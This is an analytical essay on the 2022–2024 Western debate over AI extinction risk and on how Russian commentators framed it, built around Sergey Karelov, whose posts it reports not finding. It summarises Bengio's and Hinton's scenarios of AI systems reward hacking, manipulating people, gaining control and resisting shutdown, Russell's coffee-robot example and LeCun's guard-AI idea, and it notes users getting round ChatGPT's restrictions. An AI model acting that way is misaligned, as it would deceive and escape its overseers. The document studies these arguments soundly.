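# Sergey Karelov's coverage of the Western debate on AI extinction risk, 2022 to 2024

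## Karelov, his channel and its Russian-language setting

Sergey Karelov writes *Малоизвестное интересное* ("Little-known and interesting"), a Russian-language channel that comments on artificial intelligence among other subjects. Between 2022 and 2024, some of the best-known AI researchers and executives in the West warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and others in the field disagreed. Russians who did not follow the debate in English learned about it from journalists, scholars and channel authors, who chose what to pass on and how to frame it.

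It is not yet known how Karelov framed the Western debate on AI extinction risk. Fourteen searches in Russian and English found none of his posts from 2022 to 2024, and no scholar or journalist who cites him. The Telegram page @theworldisnoteasy, which is most likely his channel, would not open, and no Medium account turned up. His profession, the channel's starting date, its readership and the usual form of its posts are also unknown. The posts may well exist where the search tools could not find them.

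There is one possible trace of him in print, a working paper by Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018) for the Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow, *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and social consequences of the use of artificial intelligence technologies"). It lists an S. V. Karelov first among its five authors, though the list is alphabetical and the title page gives no biography. If he is the same man, he was writing about AI's effects on society four years before ChatGPT. But a matching surname and initial are weak evidence that he is, and a 2018 paper couldn't show what he thought of the warnings of 2023.

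### Terms and dates

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would be far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The fear of extinction is mostly that developers will build AGI and superintelligence will follow before anyone has solved alignment.

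The main public events took place within a single year. Most of the dates below come from Semenov's (2023) review article *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial intelligence in society"), published in *Doklady*, a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The dates of OpenAI's releases come from T-invariant's *Fear and trembling*, and the date of Hinton's departure comes from Fortune (2023).

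- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on its GPT-3.5 model.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the pause letter, which calls for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google, partly to speak about the dangers of AI.
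- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, publishes its one-sentence extinction statement.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, present voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first international summit on the risks of AI.

### What Russian readers could find in 2023

T-invariant is a Russian-language science site with machine-translated English versions. Its editors took the subject seriously before the pause letter was published. In February 2023, *Where is artificial intelligence taking us?* recommended an interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to "those who have not yet realized how serious things are."

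The letter itself was received less favorably. T-invariant covered it in *Letter from Billionaires*, whose headline also included the words "Stop Artificial Intelligence!" The editors summarized the letter fairly, naming Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, mentioning more than a thousand other signers, and explaining that the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. But all four commentators they published opposed the letter.

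Some of the objections were practical. Elena Bunina, a professor of mathematics at Bar-Ilan University, thought a freeze would drive development underground, where people would use it for harm. She also expected talks on the ethics of AI to stop along with the training. Anton Kuznetsov, a philosopher at Moscow State University, thought no power could halt the research. Vladimir Gubailovsky, who has written a book on AI and the brain, agreed and added an argument from history. When the nuclear project began, few people had power stations in mind, and in the early days of the Internet everyone talked about freedom and nobody about a "digital prison." He was mocking earlier Future of Life Institute principles that made benefit to all humanity the goal of AI research. His examples could just as well support a pause, because people who didn't foresee the digital prison are not well placed to rule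 out something worse.

The commentators had more to say about the motives behind the letter. Kuznetsov found its content uninteresting and thought it was published to convince the public, and through the public investors, that something revolutionary was happening in AI. Andrey Sebrant, a marketing director at the Russian search company Yandex, named the Musk Foundation as a main donor to the Future of Life Institute, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency entrepreneur, as an earlier one. He then recalled Musk's quarrel with OpenAI and argued that Musk had lost control of the language models he would need for his humanoid robot. Gubailovsky suspected that Musk disliked seeing investment move from Tesla and SpaceX to language models.

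These theories are hard to reconcile. On Kuznetsov's account the signers were trying to raise interest in AI, while on the other two Musk was trying to slow a boom he had missed. Perhaps different signers wanted different things. Sebrant could at least cite a donor list and a known quarrel, but neither shows whether the danger is real. Even if Musk signed out of pure spite, the systems that came after GPT-4 could still have been dangerous. Sebrant held that analysing such a letter without looking at its signers was a dead end. By that test, his readers should also have considered that he worked for a company with AI products to sell.

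Only Gubailovsky asked directly whether anything threatened humanity. He answered by citing Bill Gates's enthusiasm for ChatGPT, while noting that Microsoft was the main investor in OpenAI, and concluded that the short-term benefits were obvious and the harms no more than "a vague premonition." T-invariant thus gave its readers many reasons to distrust the signers but very little explanation of why anyone might believe them. The most even-handed comment came from ChatGPT, which the editors had also asked for its opinion. It blandly summarized the signers' worries and the objection that a pause might harm innovation, and one phrase in its answer seems to describe GPT-4 as a hypothetical model.

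After the extinction statement, the editors kept asking about motive. The question under the headline, in T-invariant's machine-translated English, was "Are they genuinely wrong, or do they benefit?", which leaves out the possibility that the signers were right. The writer did better in the article's opening, asking whether AI was really that dangerous and reporting that almost all the leaders of the field had signed, with the important exception of Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI.

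The science site T-invariant also ran *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot*, a column by Denis Tulinov against halting the training of AI models. (A "stochastic parrot" is a dismissive name for a language model, on the view that it strings likely words together without understanding them.) Tulinov writes a Telegram channel called "Vagus nerve", and Sebrant's comment on the pause letter was an excerpt from his own channel. The site was thus publishing people who write personal channels alongside university professors, and a Russian reader would have met a commentator like Karelov in that company.

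News about AI elsewhere was sometimes much lighter. The 25 July front page of the science newspaper TrV-Nauka (2023) announced an article about a ChatGPT blunder. On 5 September the newspaper announced a conversation with Mikhail Burtsev about the problems of AI.

Academician A. L. Semenov, who holds posts at Moscow State University and two other Russian institutions, wrote for a much more specialised audience and took nearly the opposite view of the warnings. He finished his article at the end of October 2023, just before the British summit opened. He accepted that public documents about AI might serve advertising or competition, but said their main purpose was to express concern, which he called unprecedented. He thought the warnings went further than those from the creators of nuclear weapons, who had at least known they were building a weapon. He gave most weight to the fact that the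 alarm came from the industry's own leaders, not from "outside" alarmists such as greens or peace campaigners.

He then printed the extinction statement in English with his own Russian translation, and named Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind among its signers. Those names would have given a different impression to a reader who had seen only the billionaires headline. Hinton and Bengio are scientists who have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a theory about Musk's business interests doesn't explain why they signed.

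Still, Semenov relied on the signers' standing almost as much as Sebrant relied on their finances. Expert alarm is some evidence of danger, since people seldom talk down their own life's work for no reason, but it is weaker evidence from the head of a company, who may gain from making his product sound powerful. Semenov accepted that AI makes a catastrophe possible, but in his section on the warnings he neither explained how extinction would happen nor mentioned any scientist who doubts it. In the same section he also covered the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that AI could be used to manipulate whole populations, and American writers' demand for consent and payment when companies use their books. He went into more detail on the European Union's planned AI law.

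Semenov was writing seven months after the pause letter, so he could also report what had come of it. The Future of Life Institute had gone back to some of the letter's original authors after six months, and as far as he could tell, none of them said that training had stopped. Kuznetsov and Gubailovsky had been right about that. But some of the letter's authors saw a link between it and new government activity on AI regulation, which would make it more than the grab for attention Kuznetsov had taken it for. They were judging their own work, though, and had a motive to think it had mattered.

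## The warnings of 2023 and how Karelov reported them

Five well-known warnings about AI appeared in the Western debate between late March and the end of May 2023. Their authors disagreed about how likely disaster was, how it would happen and, above all, what to do about it, so a Russian reader who saw coverage of only one would have had a poor idea of the others. No post by Karelov about any of the five has been found to compare with the originals.

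### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate six-month halt, because AI able to compete with human intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity."

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued that AI systems were starting to match people at general tasks, and that laboratories were racing to build stronger ones that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It said developers should build such systems only when they have good grounds to think that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the better those grounds need to be. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of computing power, and the letter replied, "That point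 is now."

They posed their fears as questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization? Only the last question concerns existential risk, and they never used the word "extinction". They left the explanation of how people would lose control to works in the footnotes, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The first work they cited was the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", the source of the phrase in Tulinov's title.

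The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. During it, the laboratories and outside experts would agree on safety rules, checked by independent auditors, to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt." The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its answers to critics, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that this was a lot to ask of six months.

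The signers' proposal would have let most AI research continue, along with the use of products already on the market. They did not ask for a ban, though a Russian reader could hardly have known that from the headline "Stop Artificial Intelligence!"

Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute proposed using the total computation in a training run, a crude but measurable standard. It replied to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. But if six months is too short for a rival to catch up, it may well be too short to make AI safe. The institute was more persuasive about the companies. It thought they might privately welcome a pause and keep going only because their competitors did, in which case a joint commitment would help all of them. It cited the precedent of recombinant DNA research, where scientists halted experiments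 and then agreed on rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Those scientists were mostly academics, though, and had no competing products to sell.

The institute also said that its own staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers first learned of the letter when they were asked to sign it. This counts against the Russian theories that traced the letter to Musk's business troubles, even if he was a major donor.

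The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. The letter's page shows 31,810, which the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes as more than 30,000 "experts." But the page invites any visitor to sign, and in the first days, after someone shared the embargoed text on social media, pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to it. The date is also somewhat unclear. The page is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March.

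### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had spent about twenty years trying to get the AI industry to take extinction seriously, but he refused to sign the letter. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that its proposed six-month pause would be better than none, but that the signers understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die."

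He argues, roughly, that the danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people. A laboratory could cross that line without noticing, because nobody can calculate in advance where it is. By default, such a system would not care about people or any other sentient life. Developers could in principle make it care, but they don't know how. An AI that doesn't care about people may still have a use for the atoms in their bodies, and people would lose any contest with it, much as a ten-year-old would lose at chess to the program Stockfish 15. In his view, it also wouldn't stay inside a computer for long. Some laboratories make proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, and an AI could use them to build artificial life.

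Another problem is that the designers of superhuman AI must succeed on the first attempt that matters, with a technology whose inner workings they can't read. Engineers normally learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and build the next one differently. But if the first superhuman AI fails in the way Yudkowsky describes, nobody will be left to find out why. Reaching the AI of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that long. He saw nobody with a serious plan. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

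The strength of Yudkowsky's argument depends on what happens before that first critical attempt. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will fail in ways that people survive, and engineers can learn from those failures. His argument also requires that these lessons stop being enough once a system is smarter than its makers. That seems somewhat plausible, since a system that can fool its testers is a different problem from one that can't, but he barely argues for it in the article. The chess comparison doesn't fill this gap, because hardly anyone disputes that the weaker player loses, and people disagree instead about whether the machine would be an opponent at all.

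As a remedy, Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use for training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

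Some critics took that last part as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied this in notes he added on 30 and 31 March. He said he meant that the allies should bomb the datacenter with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. His example of a country that stays out of the agreement is Russia, a detail that a Russian commentator could hardly have missed. He admitted that attacking a state that had signed nothing would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

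He did not expect governments to adopt his plan, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." He did not claim that GPT-4 would kill anyone, or that an AI has to be conscious to be dangerous.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton was much less certain. When CBS asked him in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. But he had helped to invent the technology, and at the start of May he resigned as a vice president at Google. In a tweet cited in The Logic's *Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns AI becoming increasingly dangerous*, he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, not to criticize the company.

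Hinton was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports the other reason from a conference that same week. Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but he now thought they might have a better way of learning.

The explanation is that a digital neural network can be copied exactly. A network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, and it learns through small changes to these numbers. Engineers can run thousands of exact copies, give each one different data to learn from, then average the changes and apply the result to every copy. Each copy then benefits from the data given to all the others. This works because a given connection does the same job in every copy.

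Brains can't do this, since no two of them have the same wiring. A physicist who understands quantum mechanics can't copy her connection strengths into a student's brain. She can only talk and write, and the student has to adjust his own brain until he can give similar answers. In the abstract of his 25 May lecture, included in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton describes a trade-off. An analog machine like the brain can run on very little power by using the quirks of its own hardware, but what it has learned is lost when that hardware fails. A digital computer needs far more energy, but its knowledge can outlast any particular machine.

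Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, says this sharing lets chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he puts the advantage in sharing information at a factor of millions. These are rough figures, and holding more knowledge, as a library does, is not the same as thinking better. Hinton also expected machines to overtake people because language models held so much knowledge with far fewer connections than a brain. This suggests an efficient way of learning, although the models had also been trained on vastly more text than any person could read.

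Hinton's second argument was about goals, since a much smarter machine need not be dangerous. AI lacks people's built-in motives, such as hunger and staying alive, but he expected that someone would sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps toward a task. More control helps with almost any task, so a capable system would soon settle on control as a subgoal. It would not need a body to gain control because, in Brown's account of the talk, a system that had learned manipulation from every novel and from Machiavelli could get people to pull the levers for it.

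Hinton told the conference that he would have liked to push "a nice, simple solution" but didn't have one. He said that stopping development might be rational but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing and AI had so much to offer medicine. His one hope was that countries would cooperate, since an AI takeover would be bad for all of them. He also worried about more immediate problems, such as fake text and pictures that ordinary people can't tell from real ones. By late 2023 he had decided that the most urgent research question was how to ensure that a digital superintelligence never wants to take control.

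### Bengio's route to a rogue AI

Hinton argued in a few sentences that a capable system could come to have a harmful goal. Later in May, Yoshua Bengio made the same argument in much more detail in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, then set out to show that someone could build one.

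He began with the hypothesis that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine. His second hypothesis was that a computer which learned as well as a person would go on to surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what its copies learned and read the whole internet. Hinton commented on a draft, and the argument clearly overlaps with his. Developers already knew how to train systems to pursue goals, so they should also be able to build a superintelligence that pursues them. If its goals did not reliably include human well-being, it would be potentially rogue.

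That last step is nearly true by definition, as Bengio more or less acknowledged. He gave several answers to the more interesting question of how a system would come to have such goals.

- **Somebody asks for it.** Once the recipe is public, one genocidal person with the right skills and hardware is enough. Users had needed only a few months to get around ChatGPT's restrictions on racist and violent speech.
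- **A harmless goal leads to a harmful subgoal.** Someone tells an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions were unclear about what counted as harm.
- **The system learns to cheat.** Developers train it with rewards, and it finds a way to get the reward without doing the task. Bengio compares this to an experiment in which an animal can press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centers of its brain, and does so until it starves. An AI in that position might do anything to keep the reward coming, including preventing people from switching it off.
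- **Competition selects for it.** Companies and armies keep whichever systems perform best, and those may be the more autonomous and deceptive ones.

Bengio used corporations as a familiar example of this cheating. Society wants useful goods from them but tells them to maximize profit, which is easier to measure, within the law. They find loopholes and lobby to change the law. The comparison shows that a mismatch between what people want and what they reward can do real damage without anyone intending it. It is also somewhat reassuring, since societies have mostly survived the damage corporations do. Bengio would answer that corporations need people to carry out their actions, and that a superintelligence might not.

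The first route is the simplest, and solving alignment wouldn't close it, because someone could decline to use even a proven method for building safe AI. In TIME, Yudkowsky had worried mainly about developers who build a lethal system by mistake, and had said much less about people who would build one on purpose.

Bengio suggested, as a good start, using national law and international treaty to ban AI systems that exceed GPT-4's abilities and have autonomy and agency. His ban would still allow a powerful system that only answered questions about science, and he thought an AI with no agency was the safest kind he could imagine. Yudkowsky wanted to limit the size of training runs whatever their purpose, with a possible exception for biology that he was ready to drop.

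Bengio's longer-term proposals were much more ambitious. To reduce the number of people who might want to destroy humanity, he called for food, health care and psychiatric care for everyone on Earth, far less inequality, and a political order without wars. Most of this would be good to have anyway, but it is hard to take seriously as protection against rogue AI, because by Bengio's own account a single angry person is enough, and social reform can't eliminate every such person. He rejected the alternative of a world dictatorship that watches every citizen, because he thought such a government would care mostly about keeping its power.

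He gave no date or probability for a rogue AI, and nearly all his conclusions contain the word "could." That makes them easy to defend, but a reader who accepts them all still doesn't know whether or when to expect one. The language models of the day had "little or no agency," he wrote, although Auto-GPT, a program built on such models, had already shown that people could turn them into systems that pursue goals.

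### The extinction statement

The last of the five warnings is a single sentence, which states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that deliberately contains no argument. According to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make it easier. The organizers also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A researcher who is privately afraid may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would laugh. She has less reason to keep quiet once she has seen their names on the list and knows that they can see it too.

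The list of names on the extinction statement mattered more than its wording. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organizers noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. Professors from Chinese universities had signed, as had Albert Efimov, chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, so a Russian commentator could have presented the statement as more than a Western affair. The organizers had also confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the pause letter's problem with false names.

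The signers endorsed only the sentence itself. They did not say how AI would cause extinction, how likely this was or when it might happen, and they did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, institutions and an international effort like the one against nuclear war, and said that governments should deal with misinformation and malicious use at the same time.

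Someone could sign the statement in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred or thought it nearly certain. The head of an AI company could sign it and still start a larger training run. The statement is therefore good evidence that many leading researchers took extinction seriously in May 2023, but almost no evidence of what they expected to happen or wanted done.

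The three men have stood by their warnings since. Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. He also told a podcast that something very powerful and indifferent to you "generally destroys you," a remark quoted in ForkLog's *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats*. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes Hinton's campaign to warn governments and the public. In October 2026, Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies.

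## The sceptics' objections and where Karelov stood

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 and the best-known of the sceptics, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but thinks they are wrong about extinction. He told MIT Technology Review that the fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous," a remark quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms over surging* (2023).

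In October 2023 LeCun used Facebook to ask experts who did not believe in the extinction threat to speak up. Bengio objected, and the two argued in public, as The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reports. LeCun wanted unworried experts to see how many others agreed with them, much as the Center for AI Safety had wanted for worried researchers in May.

### Language models and cats

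LeCun's simplest argument is that the AI of the time was not nearly intelligent enough to be an existential threat. He told the Financial Times that the idea of AI killing humanity was "absurd", and that debates about existential risk were "very premature" until there was a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat, according to ForkLog's *Meta says AI fears are 'premature'*. A year later he said that cats can reason and plan to some extent, while language models can't. The models, he said, show only that "you can manipulate language and not be smart," as quoted in Українська правда's *Concerns about the existential threat of AI are complete nonsense, says Meta* (2024).

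LeCun's doubts concern the way language models work. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* opens with his view that such models are not the route to superhuman AI.

One of his reasons is that errors compound as an answer gets longer. Suppose each token has a small, independent chance, *e*, of sending the answer off track, and the model never recovers from an error. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on track is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one percent, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37 percent chance of staying on track and an answer of 1,000 tokens has almost none, so long chains of reasoning should fail.

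The formula holds only if the model never recovers from an error. People also make slips at a fairly steady rate when they calculate, but they still finish long calculations because they check their work and correct it. If a model can do the same, the formula doesn't apply to it.

In an opinion piece that autumn, Bengio wrote that his "apprehension steadily grew" as language models made large advances over the previous year, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. He expected this progress to produce dangerously powerful systems soon. LeCun could accept that the models had improved and still doubt that further progress of the same kind would lead to general intelligence.

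He accused some technology leaders of believing that superhuman AI was "just around the corner" and would have all the characteristics of current language models, but he never claimed that it was impossible. If he is right about the models, people have more time and may face a different kind of machine, which would not necessarily be safe.

The comparison with cats is also a bit misleading. A cat is much better than a chatbot at judging a jump onto a kitchen counter, but that isn't the kind of skill that makes people fear a takeover. Hinton and Bengio described disasters brought about through persuasion, programming and biology, and a system could be very good at those while remaining worse than a cat at everything a cat does.

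### Whether intelligence brings a wish for power

LeCun's second argument would apply even if superhuman AI arrived tomorrow. He thinks intelligence doesn't make anything want to dominate. People want power over one another because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank. A machine has no such history and will have only the drives its designers give it.

LeCun had argued about this with Bengio and Stuart Russell long before ChatGPT. In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article telling readers not to fear the Terminator, and a long dispute followed on Facebook. Russell's standard example is a robot told to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it could resist being switched off if it worked out that it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings of 2023 relied on the same idea, that a harmless goal can lead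 to a dangerous subgoal.

LeCun replied that these "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives." He asked why, if that were false, orangutans don't try to dominate. They are intelligent but live mostly alone, and evolution gave them little interest in dominating others.

This argument is better than it may sound. Orangutans are fairly intelligent but don't seem to spend their lives seeking power, and developers will presumably try to build machines that are like them in this respect. But male orangutans do fight each other, occasionally to the death. Orangutans also have little to gain from more power, since they want fruit and mates and couldn't plan a conquest. A system that could make such plans, and had a goal that more resources would always help with, would be in a very different situation.

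LeCun's orangutan example therefore can't show what AI systems will be like, because that depends on what training produces. Bengio worried that companies and armies would keep whichever systems performed best, including the deceptive ones. LeCun's argument also doesn't address people who would deliberately give a machine harmful goals. Bengio raised that danger again in the Facebook exchange of October 2023, along with the danger that an AI's drive to preserve itself would threaten people.

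### Making AI safe step by step

Still, most developers don't want to build a tyrant, and LeCun expects them to take sensible precautions. In 2019 he said that the danger belonged to a fantasy world, in which people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them terrible objectives and no safeguards. He proposed several safeguards:

- Give the machine a limited task. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay switched on.
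- Write safety terms into its objective, and keep the ability to add new ones when it misbehaves, as people do with laws.
- Remember that it is a physical object, which people can attack.
- Build a second AI whose only job is to neutralize the first. LeCun thought the specialist would win every time if it had similar computing power.

All of these are reasonable to try, and safety researchers have worked on versions of most of them. But they are research problems, and LeCun talks about them as if they were items on a checklist. Somebody has to write a safety term that captures what people mean by harm, and the lack of one is what went wrong in Bengio's story of the AI that fixes climate change with a virus. People can add a new term later only if the machine allows it, and a machine pursuing its present objective has some reason not to.

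Using a second AI as a guard is the least convincing idea. Specialists beat generalists at chess, where the rules are fixed and both sides know them, but stopping a superintelligence that may attempt anything is hardly a specialized task. The guard would itself have to be extremely capable, so people would need to know they could trust it.

LeCun expects engineers to build systems, see what goes wrong and repair it, which is roughly how people made most other technology safe. He therefore doesn't think anyone needs to solve all these problems in advance. In his view, trying to make superintelligence safe today is much like trying to design a safe nuclear reactor without knowing any nuclear physics. A reader quoted in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* sums up his attitude as a plan to push ahead and think again if the situation starts to look bleak.

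The plan depends on people having time to reconsider. LeCun has said that a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability before anyone can react, is "utterly impossible." The same reader was sympathetic, having found Yudkowsky's most extreme version crazy, but thought "utterly impossible" was too strong. That seems right, because even if a very fast takeoff may be unlikely, it is hard to see what could justify ruling it out. LeCun and Yudkowsky also disagree most sharply on this point, because Yudkowsky expects the failure that matters to leave nobody to make repairs.

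LeCun has earned some deference because he kept working on neural networks when most of his field had given up on them, and he turned out to be right. But knowing how to make a system work is different from knowing how it will fail, and Hinton and Bengio have the same record. Hinton complained that by calling the risk minuscule, LeCun gave great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to the opinions of equally qualified experts. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of the opposite.

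The two camps could have agreed on funding for safety work. In October 2023, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts proposed that companies and governments devote a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. Someone who believes that safety is ordinary engineering has no obvious reason to oppose that spending.

LeCun and Bengio disagreed more deeply about open-source AI. LeCun told Bengio that people could keep AI under control through open collaboration, with many developers free to inspect and improve the same models. Bengio feared that once the recipe was public, a single person could use it for mass murder. Openness probably helps people find flaws, but some of those people would like to exploit them.

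### Who gains from the fear

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain in 2011, was more concerned with how the warnings would affect the industry. In the autumn of 2023, he told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to provoke strict regulation that would shut down competition. In his newsletter, he wrote that his greatest fear for AI was that lobbyists would use overhyped risks such as extinction to win rules that suppressed open-source software and crushed innovation.

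The theory at least makes economic sense. Audits and licences cost much the same whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand, so a start-up may not be able to pay for them as a giant can. A market leader might therefore welcome rules that it would have to obey itself. This motive is more plausible than those Russian commentators had attributed to Musk in the spring, because it doesn't depend on one man's grudges.

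LeCun took a milder view. "Lying is a big word that I haven't used," he wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat. He thought some of the leaders were sincerely afraid but had an "unwarranted superiority complex", which led them to believe that they, but not the public, could be trusted with powerful AI. He agreed with Ng about the result, telling the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive" because it would entrench the largest firms.

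His version is stronger, because a sincere fear can be just as useful to a company as a false one. But LeCun had a stake in the debate too. In the same post, he praised Meta for releasing its models openly and "not lying about AI existential risk," and rules against open release would have hurt Meta more than its rivals.

Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google, which would be an odd thing to do if he were part of a big-tech conspiracy. Bengio, a university professor, doesn't fit the theory well either. Ng could reply that companies were exploiting fears they hadn't invented, but that is a much less serious accusation than lying.

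The dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill, in 2024 gave some evidence against the theory that large companies were talking up extinction to get regulation. The bill would have made the developers of the most expensive models adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and LeCun and Ng opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, though the theory implies that they should have welcomed it. Anthropic gave an amended version cautious support, and the governor vetoed the bill in September. The companies may have wanted a different kind of regulation, and OpenAI said that it preferred federal rules.

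### Harms that are already here

Other critics were less concerned with whether superintelligence was coming than with what people were ignoring while they discussed it. This objection appeared within days of the pause letter, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (31 March 2023), where four experts whose work the letter cited expressed concern about it. One of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, argued that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human level, because people were already letting it influence their decisions.

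Her point is awkward for both camps. She attributes existential risk partly to present-day AI, which LeCun considers too stupid to be a threat, and her argument does not require superintelligence.

Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, called much of the extinction talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis." She thought it had caught on because people could now talk to AI, which had earlier worked mostly out of sight inside other products. This visceral experience fed both excitement and anxiety. This may well explain why the public began to worry in 2023, but it is less helpful in explaining Hinton's concern, since he already had decades of experience with neural networks.

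The subject came up again at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, where LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. *Munk AI debate*, an essay whose author sides with Bengio and Tegmark, lists five ways the two teams talked past each other. It responds to the complaint about distraction that by this logic "everything distracts from everything."

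That is a good reply to the general principle, but two problems with the same technology, unlike earthquakes and tooth decay, compete for the same hearings, the same officials and often the same funders, so the distraction could be real. To show that it was real in 2023, the critics needed to identify another cause that governments had neglected because of the talk about extinction. The remedies also overlap quite a lot. The pause letter's proposals included audits, watermarks and legal liability, which would all help against fraud and misinformation even if no AI ever tried to take over.

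Some people, such as the security expert Schneier, belonged to neither camp. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he had signed the extinction statement but did not think AI could cause human extinction. He took the statement to mean that AI was a risk like pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over." Headlines saying that experts were warning of extinction surprised him. His reading is generous, since the statement contains the words "risk of extinction", but it shows that signing did not prove a person held the belief that newspapers reported. A commentator in another language who relied on those headlines would have repeated the mistake.

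### Karelov's own position

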